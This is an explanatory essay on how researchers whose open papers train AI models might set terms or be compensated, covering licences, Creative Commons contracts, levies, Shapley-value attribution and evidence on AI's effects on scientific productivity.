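Creative Commons spent more than twenty years making work easier to reuse, and in 2026 it began drafting a contract that would require AI developers to give something back. In *A Principled Approach as the Sands Shift*, its chief executive, Anna Tumadóttir (2026), explains that copyright exceptions in many countries may allow training regardless of a work's licence. People who would share their work on certain terms therefore have few ways to set those terms, and some close off their work instead.

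Creative Commons' *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026) gives examples of limits on access and reuse. The ACM, a computer science society that publishes journals, now recommends a licence that forbids commercial use and altered versions. News publishers block bots, which also stops archives from saving their pages. X began charging for its data feed, which hurt researchers.

Conditions are a loss if researchers would otherwise keep sharing everything freely, but supporters of conditions expect more researchers to lock their collections. In that case, "conditional access is better than no access", as Creative Commons' *Update on CC Signals* (2026) puts it. Supporters disagree about what developers should have to do.

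### Asking the author

Kochetkov (2025), in *Who Owns the Knowledge?*, argues that authors should be able to refuse AI training on their work, even where a court would call it fair use. One of his reasons is that when a chatbot repeats a finding without its source, it breaks the scholarly custom of giving credit. Authors might refuse through a new "NT" (no train) clause in Creative Commons licences. He also wants contracts to stop publishers from training on articles without the author's consent, and universities to set the same rule for their staff's work. Under his proposal, governments would agree on minimum standards so that developers could not simply move to the most lenient country.

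Kochetkov points out the main weakness himself. Outsiders cannot see most training datasets, so an author who refused could not tell whether developers had complied.

The default may matter more than authors' right to refuse, because most authors will probably do nothing. Their papers would then stay in under an opt-out rule and stay out if developers had to ask first. Kochetkov reports that when the UK government consulted on this, 88% of more than 11,500 responses favoured requiring a licence in all cases. Only 3% favoured the opt-out that the government preferred, though people with a stake in the outcome are the most likely to respond.

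In *The Third Option*, Ochiai (2026) proposes offering authors an addendum just after a journal has accepted their paper. Authors who sign it permit certain kinds of training in return for some benefit. Signing can't affect the editors' decision, which they have already made. Ochiai argues that publishers can lose authors' trust by selling their back catalogues without clear rules, and that asking permission for old papers is expensive and may not get many authors to agree.

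The addendum is a contract, so the journal could enforce it. The addendum could also include a right to audit what developers do with the papers. Authors who changed their minds could keep a paper out of later versions of the dataset, but not out of models already trained on it.

It is less clear why a developer would pay. If the mathematician's preprint is on arXiv, the developer probably has it already. Ochiai answers that the addendum can supply more than permission, such as a record of where each text came from and cleared rights for other people's material in it. A developer worried about lawsuits might pay for that. Nobody knows how many authors would sign, but Ochiai outlines a way to find out.

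### Share-alike licences

A share-alike licence lets anyone adapt a work if they release the new version on the same terms. If a model counted as an adaptation of the papers used to train it, a developer that used share-alike papers would have to release the model too.

Martin Paul Eve, who works on the Knowledge Commons project at Michigan State University, defends these licences in a passage quoted by Library Learning Space (2025). He says it makes no sense to let a large publisher rework open material into a closed book without requiring it to open the book in turn. The same reasoning applies to closed models. Requiring developers to open them would answer Williams's complaint about private gain better than a fee would, because the public would get what the developers built. The Allen Institute already does roughly this by choice.

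Authors would have to enforce the licence in court, and Eve himself thinks that legal protection for academic work is unlikely. Kochetkov reports that one US court called it "nonsensical" to treat a model as an adaptation of the books it was trained on. Developers have already trained closed models on Wikipedia's text, which carries a share-alike licence. Even if courts enforced the condition, a developer could train on CC BY papers instead of share-alike ones, so the licence would be effective only if much of a field used it.

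Researchers have also asked Eve's project whether licences that forbid commercial use or adaptations would keep their work out of training. Kochetkov thinks they might in some circumstances, but notes that a company could start charging for a model that is free today.

### From signals to contracts

Creative Commons first tried a voluntary approach called CC signals, which it announced in June 2025. These machine-readable labels would let the owner of a collection state what they wanted from developers in return for its use. SiliconANGLE (2025) described a draft in which owners could ask for money or help in kind, or allow their files to be used only for open-source models. Developers did not have to comply, but Creative Commons hoped that many people asking together would be harder to ignore. It planned a test version for November 2025.

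That version did not appear. In April 2026 Creative Commons reported that the people it consulted had consistently told it that signals without enforcement "do not meaningfully shift power". It had also considered rewriting its licences, but they cover only copyright and related rights, and they are useful partly because everyone knows what they permit. Some members of the open movement saw any attempt to control AI uses that copyright doesn't cover as a betrayal, while others saw it as essential. In September Creative Commons acknowledged that licences alone could not solve the problems AI creates for sharing.

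CC signals has since become a standard contract. Creative Commons' *Advancing CC Signals* (2026) says an organisation could use it when offering a whole collection through a data feed or a bulk download. The May plan would put more conditions on heavy users and none on uses in the public interest. Creative Commons also wants to require credit, although it accepts that it is generally impossible to trace a chatbot's answer to a particular training source. The Wikimedia Foundation, Cambridge University Press and Assessment, and MIT Open Learning were among the organisations that discussed the contract in Chicago in November. A public test version is due in early 2027.

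A contract can bind a developer even where copyright law would allow the training, and an organisation could sue over a breach or cut off the developer's access. But a contract binds only those who sign it, so if arXiv required one for bulk downloads, a developer could still collect many of the papers from authors' own web pages or from Common Crawl. The organisation therefore has to block crawlers or offer something better than crawlers can collect, as Wikimedia does with its paid feeds. Someone would also have to decide which uses are in the public interest, and Hansen objects to that kind of sorting.

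Kochetkov also supports Really Simple Licensing, a standard for putting terms in the files that crawlers read when they visit a website. Site owners can ask for credit, a small payment per visit, or a payment each time a model produces an answer. Compliance is voluntary here too. To enforce the terms, site owners need help from a company such as Cloudflare or Fastly, which delivers web pages for other sites and can block crawlers that don't comply.

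### Disclosure of training sources

An author can't enforce any of these conditions without knowing what a developer trained on, so Kochetkov wants governments to require disclosure as one of the first steps. California has required developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data since January 2026. These summaries, like those published under EU law, are too general to show whether a developer used a particular paper.

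Disclosure has the advantage of leaving papers as open as before. It is also feasible, since the Allen Institute publishes its training data. Commercial developers have reasons to resist it, because competitors could copy a good selection and authors could use the list of sources as evidence in court. Disclosure alone gives contributors only information, but they would need it for almost any other claim.

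### Bargaining as a group

One paper is such a small part of a model's training data that its author has almost no bargaining power. Vincent, a computer scientist who writes a newsletter on data and bargaining power, suggests that contributors negotiate in groups, using standard contracts and estimates of what their data is worth.

Vincent argues that some AI companies would gain from stricter rules, because competitors can train on their models' answers just as the companies trained on everyone else's work. In his example, a company is about to lose $5 billion in contracts to a cheaper model built this way. It supports rules that cost it $2 billion in back payments and $1 billion in new data costs but also stop the competitor, so it ends up $2 billion better off. The company gains only if the rules bind the competitor, which might be in another country. Vincent admits that any company would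 prefer an exemption that let it keep getting its own data for free.

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes several ways to organise such groups. In a data trust, a trustee controls the pooled data and has a duty to the people it concerns. A data cooperative belongs to its members, like a credit union. People can also build models together, as the BigScience workshop did when it trained an openly licensed language model on a publicly funded supercomputer.

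Garrido-Merchán assesses these arrangements against Ostrom's principles, one of which is that people affected by the rules should be able to change them. He warns of free-riding, the shortage of computing power, and "openwashing", in which a company presents a model as more open than it is.

Free-riding is the biggest problem for researchers. A group can bargain over data only if it can withhold it, and nobody can withhold a paper that is free to download. Collective bargaining is therefore more promising for data that researchers haven't published yet. Vincent recognises that openly shared data can weaken another group's bargaining position, but he would still let communities publish openly.

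### Public ownership, taxes and fees

A government could collect money from developers without anyone withholding a paper. Guillen asks whether the public should own part of any company that relies on federally funded research. He suggests the US government could instead put a special tax on large technology companies or charge a licensing fee. He offers these as starting points, and says he knows of no new arrangement that is both realistic and complete.

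Public ownership could also give the public a say in what companies do, because shares can carry votes. But most technology companies rely on federally funded research to some extent, so someone would have to decide how much reliance justifies public ownership. The government would also lose money on its shares if strict regulation made them less valuable. A licensing fee is awkward because nobody owns a theorem. A tax avoids these problems, though legislators could spend the proceeds on something other than research.

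Suppose, using invented round numbers, that developers earn $100 billion a year from AI and governments levy 1% of it, or $1 billion. If 10 million researchers wrote the papers used in training, an equal split would give each of them $100 a year, or $80 if finding, verifying and paying each one costs $20. With the same $1 billion, research funders could award 4,750 grants of $200,000 after spending 5% on administration.

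Researchers might not be entitled to the whole levy, because models also learn from other people's work. If researchers got only 13.6% of it, the share of academic PDFs in Olmo 3's training mix, each would be due $13.60, which is less than the cost of paying them. Funders could still award 646 grants with that money. Even if researchers received all of a 10% levy, each would get less than $1,000 a year after costs.

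A levy is therefore much better suited to funding research than to paying authors. This fits Guillen's view that the claim belongs to the public as well as to researchers. The mathematician would have a better chance of a grant, but so would a colleague who had never shared anything. Universities might also pay part of the levy. If they accounted for 2% of developers' sales and developers passed on the full cost, they would pay $20 million of the $1 billion.

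### What the Leiden Declaration asks for

Mathematicians have made some of these demands together. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), by Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, grew out of a conference in the Netherlands in September 2025. A working group of sixteen spent eight months on the text and published it on 2 June 2026. In May, OpenAI had announced that AI had solved the unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry (Sloman, 2026, *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*).

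The International Mathematical Union, the field's main global organisation, endorsed the declaration, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. The union's secretary general, Christoph Sorger, wrote that he did not expect every colleague to agree with every sentence, according to Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*.

The working group asks mathematicians to disclose in each paper which tools and computing resources they used. If AI helped with a result, they should try to find and credit the work behind it, and say so in the paper if they can't. They alone remain responsible for whether the proof is correct. They should also consider whether a developer's conduct fits the declaration, and whether a smaller or non-proprietary tool would do, even if the result takes longer.

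Mathematical societies and funders should support public laboratories independent of industry, and help mathematicians get lawyers when dealing with companies. The working group asks governments to strengthen authors' legal protection, regulate the AI industry and pay for public computing. It also tells them to consult experts instead of relying on press releases about mathematical results.

The working group wants societies to draw up sample licences for AI training. It says nobody should use material for training "without consent", and that publishing agreements should let authors opt out. These standards differ when an author says nothing, which counts as refusal under the first and agreement under the second. The group also supports open science, but doesn't explain whether a CC BY licence counts as consent. It probably thinks not, since it complains that developers exploited licences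 "not made with artificial intelligence in mind".

The declaration asks that developers' collaborations with mathematicians meet the profession's own standards and leave people free to speak about company policies, but it does not ask developers for money. A journal can reject a paper that doesn't disclose its tools, but the working group acknowledges that mathematicians have no comparable role in corporate decisions. The people most likely to have to follow the declaration are therefore the mathematicians it was meant to protect. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, and Guillen complains that the company was not open about its methods, prompts or data.

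### Too restrictive or too late

Defenders of open access such as Hansen worry that conditions would shut out almost everyone except rich developers. Creative Commons shares some of this concern. Its general counsel, Sarah Hinchliff Pearson, warned in *Takeaways from a London Workshop on CC Signals* that new tools could go so far to satisfy creators that they fail to benefit the commons.

One objection to conditions is that they would favor large developers. This is a strong objection to asking permission for every paper, which could cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one, but a weak one to a levy on revenue, because a university group that gives its model away would owe nothing. Besides, large developers already gain the most from sharing without conditions.

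Other critics say that conditions come too late. Kochetkov writes in *Copyright, GenAI, and the future of academic publishing* (Leiden Madtrics) that removing one work's influence from a trained model isn't technically feasible. Companies that have already trained models would keep an advantage if new restrictions applied only to new models, and he thinks extending the restrictions to existing models could destabilise the industry. Millions of papers carry CC BY licences that authors can't easily change, so new conditions might protect only new work.

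Developers keep training new models and will want the papers researchers write next year, so it isn't too late to set terms for those papers. Companies that started early would keep some of their lead, partly because they can use their existing models to write training data for new ones. A government could tax the revenue from any model, no matter when the developer trained it, but a tax would not help an author who wanted credit or would have refused permission.

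## How much of a model's value comes from the work it was trained on

To set a fair levy or fee, a government would need to estimate how much of a model's value comes from the training material and how much from the developer. Williams thinks the material supplies most of it. Meta has argued in court that a single book supplies almost none. Both could be right, because a large collection of books can add a lot of value even if removing any one of them would make little difference.

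### What it would cost to write the text again

Williams relies on an estimate of costs. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, took 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024 and asked what it would cost to hire people to write each model's training text from scratch. They assumed that the writers produce 30 words a minute, with almost no time to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. The cost in dollars is then

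$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{number of words}}{30 \times 60} \times 3.85$$

Under Kandpal and Raffel's formula, a trillion words would cost about $2.1 billion. A 5,000-word academic paper would cost $11, for 2.8 hours of typing, even if the author, like our mathematician, spent two years on it. Kandpal and Raffel kept both assumptions low on purpose. Their formula puts the Encyclopaedia Britannica at $85,560, but the fifteenth edition cost $32 million to produce, before printing.

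They compared these sums with estimates of what developers spent on training, which cover chips, electricity and, for some models, engineers' pay. For every model, the text would have cost at least ten times as much as the training. It would have cost 300 times as much for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 6,000 times as much for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. For three of the ten organisations whose finances they checked, the text would have cost more than a year's revenue.

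These costs don't establish Williams's claim that the work inside AI companies is "incidental" compared with the training material, because something can be expensive to produce and still be worth nothing. Paying people to copy out last year's bus timetables by hand, for example, would produce expensive but worthless copies. The formula has the same weakness, since it puts the same price on a page of advertising as on a page of proof.

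The low wage makes this a cautious estimate of the text's cost, but it could still overstate the text's value. A developer that had to pay $20 billion for its text would probably train on much less of it. The ratio can also change for reasons unrelated to the text. It would double if a developer found a way to train the same model for half the money, though the text would be worth no more.

Kandpal and Raffel also call the unpaid labour a debt, but people don't usually owe the full cost of whatever they learn from. They discuss this objection with the example of a software engineer who learns about the programming language Rust from a blog post, makes an employer's products faster and gets a raise. It would be unreasonable to say the engineer owes the blogger money. Kandpal and Raffel also mention the argument that permissive licences such as CC BY lessen any obligation to pay. In science,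 a university or a grant has usually paid for the writing already, so if the cost of writing papers did create a debt, developers would owe much of it to the public.

Kandpal and Raffel suggest that developers could pay royalties instead of the full cost up front. But a royalty is a percentage, and no one can work out what the percentage should be from the cost of the text.

### Removing one work, or all of them

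One way to measure an input's contribution is to see how much value is lost when it is removed. Without any training text, there would be no model, so by this measure the text contributes all of the model's value. But the same is true of chips and engineers, so the contributions add up to more than 100%.

The marginal value of a work is what the model loses if the developer removes that work and keeps everything else. It is usually close to zero for one paper among millions.

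The difference between these measures came up when thirteen authors sued Meta in the US District Court for the Northern District of California for training its Llama models on their books. Meta argued in its *Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) that any individual book contributes negligibly to a model's performance, and so has insignificant economic value as training data. But books as a group are "especially valuable training data", the judge wrote in the *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), because they are long, consistent and generally well written. One Meta employee had called books the best resource the team could think of, and the company's head of generative AI had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences.

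Even a large group of works can have a low marginal value. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on a collection of educational web pages, with and without the sites that were blocking AI crawlers by January 2025. Leaving those sites out removed 8% of the text but did not lower the average score on ten general tests, which was 42.5 with them and 42.8 without them. The researchers then also removed 1,158 news publishers, and the average was 42.6. They think other sites made up for the loss by republishing articles or covering the same facts.

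Medicine was an exception. The researchers took a model that had trained without the blocked sites and added the medical ones back near the end of its training. It scored 63.0 on questions drawn from biomedical papers, compared with 61.4 for a model that finished training without those sites. Adding back blocked mathematics and science sites made no difference on a science test, but its questions stopped at the level of introductory college courses, so it couldn't show a loss of research-level knowledge. It is also unclear whether the results hold for larger models.

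General tests can miss the loss of particular facts. The model answered 28.9% of questions about New York Times articles correctly when trained with the blocked sites, and 27.5% without them. The gap is small because many outlets report the same news, but our mathematician's theorem might appear in only one preprint. Removing that preprint would barely change a general score, even though a chatbot could probably no longer explain the proof without looking up the paper.

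### The Shapley value

Total value can credit every participant with everything, and marginal value can credit every author with nothing. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the value of a joint project that avoids both results. Imagine that the participants join one at a time. Each gets credit for the amount by which the project's value rises when they join, averaged over every possible order of joining. The shares always add up to the full value. Participant $i$'s share is

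$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ participants, $S$ is a group that might have joined before $i$, and $v(S)$ is what that group could produce on its own. The square brackets contain the value $i$ adds to $S$. The fraction is the proportion of all possible orders of joining in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

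Suppose a developer can build a model worth 100 from any two of four papers. With fewer than two, the developer can't build the model, and papers beyond the second add no value. Removing any one of the four leaves three, which is still enough, so each paper has a marginal value of zero.

The developer and the four papers can join in 120 orders. In 72 of them, the developer joins after at least two papers, so it completes the model and gets the credit. In the other 48, a paper completes the model, and since the papers are interchangeable, each does so in 12. The Shapley value is therefore 60 out of 100 for the developer and 10 for each paper.

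If the model needs all four papers, the last of the five participants to join completes it. The developer and each of the four papers are last equally often, so each gets 20. A paper is now worth twice as much, although its content is the same, because the developer can't replace it.

The authors could also act as one bloc and offer all their papers or none. That leaves only two participants, and neither can create any value without the other, so they split the value equally. The table also includes a case in which the authors form two rival pairs.

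| Papers the model needs | How the authors act | Developer | Each paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two | Separately | 60 | 10 |
| Any two | As one bloc | 50 | 12.5 |
| Any two | As two rival pairs | 66.7 | 8.3 |
| All four | Separately | 20 | 20 |
| All four | As one bloc | 50 | 12.5 |

Authors have less bargaining power when other papers can replace theirs, but bargaining as a group can restore some of it. If any two papers are enough, the authors gain by forming one bloc but lose by forming rival pairs, because the developer needs only one pair. If the model needs every paper, forming a bloc reduces the authors' combined share from 80 to 50, because four essential participants now bargain as one.

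In a large literature, redundancy matters much more. If a developer needs any 1,000 of 100,000 similar papers, the developer's Shapley value is about 99 out of 100, and the papers share the remaining 1. But developers can be redundant too. If two rival developers could each make the same model and the authors formed a single bloc, the authors would get about 67 and each developer about 17.

The Shapley value is one standard for dividing revenue fairly, but nobody is required to pay authors that share. Authors whose papers are free to download wouldn't get half the revenue by forming a bloc.

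Shapley values are also impractical to calculate exactly for a real model, because a developer would have to train a model for every possible group of participants. Five participants can form 32 groups, counting the empty one, and forty can form about a trillion. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) describes ways to approximate the values, some of which treat a bundle of data as one participant. But bundling changes the values, as it did for the four papers. According to *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025), a company could exploit this by dividing its data among shell companies to change its royalty. The paper proposes a version that rewards people for their own data, however they group it. Methods that compare a model's output with the training text need less computation, but Kandpal and Raffel doubt that they are accurate enough to decide what people get paid.

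*Market Design for AI* (2026) also criticizes these methods for dividing the value of a fixed dataset without addressing how to get people to produce more. Science depends on some work that the Shapley value would reward poorly. A paper that repeats an experiment and confirms the result may add little to a model trained on the first paper, but other researchers need it to know whether they can trust the result.

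### What scientific papers add

Most large models have already trained on papers, which makes it hard to measure how much the papers help. In *Data Darwinism Part I*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore trained two models from scratch on web pages, mathematical web text and code, leaving out scientific books and papers. They then trained two versions of each model on another 600 billion tokens. One version got more of the same material, and the other got a mix that was half scientific books and papers.

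The version with scientific writing in its training data scored higher on average across more than twenty tests, by 2.12 points for the smaller model and 2.95 points for the larger one. On questions written from scientific books and papers that the researchers had kept out of training, the gains were 5.60 and 8.40 points. Neither model improved on MATH, a set of competition problems. In these tests, scientific writing helped most with questions about science, though *Common Corpus* may still be right that it helps a model to reason.

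We can't use these gains to calculate what percentage of a developer's revenue comes from papers. A drug company might pay a lot for a model that is slightly better at biochemistry, while someone who uses a chatbot to write emails wouldn't notice the difference.

The papers also needed a lot of preparation. When the researchers filtered out junk but otherwise left the scanned text as it was, the models gained almost nothing, even on the questions written from scientific work. The researchers blame the way experts write for one another, skipping steps and assuming readers know the terms. They had one AI model clean up the text and another expand many of the papers by adding missing steps, definitions and analogies. In a comparison of the stages, cleaning alone added 0.38 points, and cleaning plus expansion added 1.36.

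It is hard to say who deserves the credit for this gain, because the papers were almost useless without the rewriting, which couldn't have been done without them. If neither adds anything without the other, the Shapley value splits the gain equally between them. But the models that did the rewriting had very likely trained on papers themselves, so researchers also have a claim to part of the rewriting's half.

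Scientific text was also more useful on general tests when it was combined with other text. The best mix was about half science, and a model that continued its training on science alone did worse. But more science always improved results on the questions written from scientific work. The value of a paper therefore depends partly on what other text the developer has and what customers want the model to do.

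*Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* used a model to reconstruct how people might have written arXiv papers. The reconstructions increased the text from 30 billion tokens to about 60 billion, so the model wrote roughly half of it. Training on this text made models better at writing than training on the original papers did, while general reasoning stayed about the same.

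Libraries of formal proofs may be less redundant than papers. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Every definition and theorem that a Lean proof uses must also exist in Lean. Volunteers have built a large shared library of them, called mathlib, and try to avoid duplicates. Removing one basic definition could break thousands of later proofs, so the people who wrote the foundations are closer to authors whose papers are all essential. Their position is weaker if a developer can get an AI model to write a replacement.

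### What developers add themselves

Developers increasingly train on material that they make or commission, and Williams notes that they spend more and more on proprietary training data. This suggests that more public text is often worth less to them than new material. It doesn't show that they could have done without the public text they had already used.

Synthetic data makes the contributors' share harder to work out. Suppose a developer trains a model on papers, uses it to write a million worked examples, and trains a second model only on those examples. A list of the second model's training data would contain no papers, although the examples depended on them. Once the first model exists, the developer may lose little by deleting the papers, so their marginal value falls even though they were essential at the start.

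Reinforcement learning also shifts some of the work to the developer. The model attempts problems, and a program rewards it for correct answers, for instance when the proof checker Lean accepts a proof. Training then makes the successful steps more likely. A model can improve this way without any new human text, but it must first be able to solve some of the problems, and it usually gains that ability by training on text.

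This early dependence can matter a lot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is worth 40 after training on text and 100 after reinforcement learning, and that reinforcement learning without the text would produce nothing. Reinforcement learning raised the value by 60, but its Shapley value is only 30, the average of 60 when it comes second and 0 when it comes first. The text gets the other 70. (Authors of papers would get only a small part of this, because most of the text comes from elsewhere and the developer did the training.)

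If more of a model's value comes from reinforcement learning in future, researchers will have a weaker claim based on their papers, but Guillen's broader claim for publicly funded research would weaken less.

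## What researchers gain by using AI tools, and what they pay

Some defenders of training on open work say AI companies compensate researchers by giving them better tools. Whether this is true depends on how much the tools help, what they cost, and whether one researcher's gain is another's loss.

### How much more researchers produce

The largest figures come from *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues (Nature, 2026). They trained a language model to recognise from a paper's title and abstract whether it used AI, then ran it on 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences, not including mathematics or computer science. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year than those who didn't, and received 4.84 times more citations. Junior scientists who used it took an average of 7.33 years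 to lead a project, compared with 8.70 for those who didn't.

This is weak evidence that chatbots benefit the people whose papers trained them, because most of the AI in the study is older than chatbots. The common methods include statistical classifiers and image-recognition networks, which a laboratory can train on its own data, such as microscope images, without using other scientists' papers. AI may also not be the cause of the advantage, since well-funded laboratories might be more likely both to adopt it and to publish a lot. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish its cause.

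Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints posted up to June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (for biology) and SSRN (mainly for social science). To detect AI writing, they had a model rewrite older abstracts and measured how the word choice changed. They counted authors as AI users from the month of their first abstract that looked machine-assisted. AI users' output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN, compared with similar authors who had no such abstracts.

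But this way of dating adoption makes output appear to rise even if AI has no effect, as Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, point out. If the detector flags each paper with probability $p$, the chance that it flags at least one of an author's $n$ papers in a month is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.2$, the chance of at least one flagged paper is 20% in a month with one paper and 67% in a month with five, so the first flagged month tends to be a busy one. The baseline month before it has no flagged papers by definition, so it tends to be quiet. For an author who posts papers at random times but at a steady average rate, output in the baseline month averages $1-p$ of the normal level. At $p = 0.2$, that is 80% of normal, so a return to normal looks like a 25% rise.

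Renault and colleagues then repeated the arXiv analysis with flags that could not indicate AI use. Flagging abstracts that contained an ordinary word such as "data" or "paper" produced an apparent rise of about 45%, and flagging papers at random produced one of about 35%, compared with about 43% for the detector.

In their reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) accept that the bias is real but show that it doesn't explain everything. They used papers from 2023 to identify AI users, whose output was 17.3% higher in early 2024 than in early 2022. The same test on data from before ChatGPT showed almost no change. The test has no control group, so the rise may include general growth in publishing. A stricter comparison, with future AI users in the control group, gave a rise of about 7%. Kusumegi and colleagues still don't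 claim that AI caused it. A gain of between 7% and 17% is more believable than 36%, at least for the models of early 2024.

Mathematicians who use newer AI models disagree about how much the models help. Pixton (2026), in *Large Language Models in Math*, estimates that they speed up his research by no more than about 15%. They write code and find papers for him, but those tasks never took up much of his time. If the tasks took 20% of it, for example, doing them four times faster would save 15% of his time, and doing them instantly would save only 20%. He says the main limit is his own understanding of the mathematics. He finds the models good at catching mistakes in his statements but poor at explaining papers. He once spent several days trying to repair an AI's proof before giving up and finding a better argument himself.

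On the other hand, Kearns and Roth (2026) describe in *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research* how they took three weeks to write a mathematical paper that would normally have taken months. They found that AI tools could turn high-level sketches into rigorous proofs. Pixton expects such differences because people work in different ways on different kinds of problem.

The best causal evidence comes from a randomised experiment by Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*. They emailed authors AI-written feedback on about half of 31,020 new arXiv papers. Those papers had 12.55% more revised versions posted over the next month than the rest. This amounts to only one extra revision for every 200 papers, because authors rarely revise a paper in any given month. The feedback came in a single email, which some authors may never have opened,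 and a revised paper isn't necessarily better.

### When everyone uses the same tools

arXiv's mathematics section listed 47,127 papers in the first eight months of 2026, 33.5% more than a year earlier. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, compared this with a weighted mix of other arXiv sections that had closely tracked mathematics until the end of 2025. Mathematics was 11.9% above what the mix predicted. That figure isn't a measure of AI's whole effect, because authors in the other sections use AI too, and something else may have happened in mathematics. The share of authors with at least ten papers in those eight months rose from 0.21% to 0.49%.

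Suppose 100 researchers each write two papers a year, and a funder divides $1 million among them in proportion to the number of papers they write. An AI tool lets anyone who uses it write three a year.

| Who uses the tool | Each user gets | Each non-user gets | Papers to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | $10,000 | 200 |
| One researcher | $14,925 | $9,950 | 201 |
| All but one | $10,033 | $6,689 | 299 |
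| Everybody | $10,000 | – | 300 |

The first person to use the tool gains almost $5,000, all of it at the others' expense. Once everybody uses it, they get the same grants as before, but they have paid for the tool and have 100 more papers to review. A researcher who then stopped using it would lose about $3,300, so each of them would pay up to that much for a tool that brings the group no extra money. So if researchers are willing to pay for AI, that doesn't show that it has made them better off as a group.

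In practice, funders don't just count papers. If AI tools help all researchers publish more, none gains an edge in the competition for jobs and grants, but the public still gains if the extra papers are good. A cure for a disease, for example, would help patients even if the researchers who found it were no richer.

Grant applications already look something like the example. Applications to 12 research funders rose by 57% between 2022 and 2025, according to the Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* The institute's director, James Wilsdon, thinks AI probably caused a significant part of the rise. With a fixed number of grants, 57% more applications would cut a 20% success rate to less than 13%. Science|Business' *Surge in proposals coincides with rising use of generative AI tools* reports success rates as low as 2% for some calls in Horizon Europe,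 the EU's research programme, though it adds that AI isn't the only cause.

Applicants still have a reason to use AI. In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) compared proposals by the same researchers, using submissions from two large American universities to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the NSF. Proposals that used AI heavily were about 4 percentage points more likely to be funded at the NIH, but there was no clear difference at the NSF. Even if AI caused the difference at the NIH, every applicant couldn't gain that advantage unless the budget grew. NIH grants with heavier AI use also led to about 5% more papers, but the increase was mostly in papers that were not highly cited.

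### Whether AI narrows what scientists study

Researchers could also lose collectively if AI led them all to the same topics. Hao and colleagues tested for this by turning each paper into a list of 768 numbers, so that papers on similar subjects lie close together. For a sample of papers with positions $p_i$ and average position $c$, they measured the distance from the centre to the farthest paper:

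$$\text{range} = \max_i \lVert p_i - c \rVert$$

The range was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI than for other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also less likely to cite one another, which suggests that the researchers weren't developing a new field together. Hao and colleagues think AI draws scientists to subjects with plenty of data.

But AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, and they can cover a narrower range of topics without narrowing science as a whole. They would narrow it only if scientists wrote them instead of more varied work, rather than in addition to it.

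Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, studied whole fields using the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. The variety of topics in mathematics and physics hardly changed. Computer science began narrowing long before ChatGPT, as researchers converged on subjects such as deep learning. Biomedical papers seemed to become more alike after 2022, largely because journals had added standard passages about licences and authors' contributions.

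Individual scientists have branched out. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine. On average, these scientists published in 2.3 fields in 2022 and 2.8 in 2025, and their papers became less concentrated in a few topics. AI may not be the reason, because authors whose writing showed more signs of AI already explored more widely before 2023, although the gap has since widened. Kusumegi and colleagues found that AI users cited more books and more recent papers, which is evidence against the fear that chatbots only point people to the classics.

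These results are compatible, because AI data analysis requires a lot of data, while a chatbot can help someone read papers in an unfamiliar field. The clearest sign of narrowing from language models is in grant proposals. Qian and colleagues ranked proposals and awards by how much they differed from what the same agency had funded the year before. Those with heavy AI use ranked lower, by about 4 or 5 places out of 100 among public awards. The change doesn't seem to be only in the wording, because the scores barely moved when they had a model rewrite old abstracts. If applicants use AI to write what funders already like, the public may get less for its money even though each applicant chose sensibly.

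### Fees, data and dependence

For someone who uses AI regularly, the fee can easily be worth paying. Suppose a university spends $50,000 a year on our mathematician's research time. If the mathematician worked 15% faster, Pixton's upper estimate, the same research would take 13% less time and save about $6,500. A subscription at $200 a month would cost $2,400 a year.

This supports the claim that researchers gain from the tools, but not the claim that developers are repaying contributors. People benefit based on how much they use AI, not on what they contributed to it. A retired mathematician whose papers helped train the model gets nothing unless she subscribes, and an investment firm that has published no mathematics can buy the same subscription. Free access for academics would come closer to repayment, because it would go to the people who write the papers. But a developer can withdraw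 it at any time, and it also serves as advertising. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, authors who had rarely used AI in their writing used slightly more of it over the following year if they had received the free feedback.

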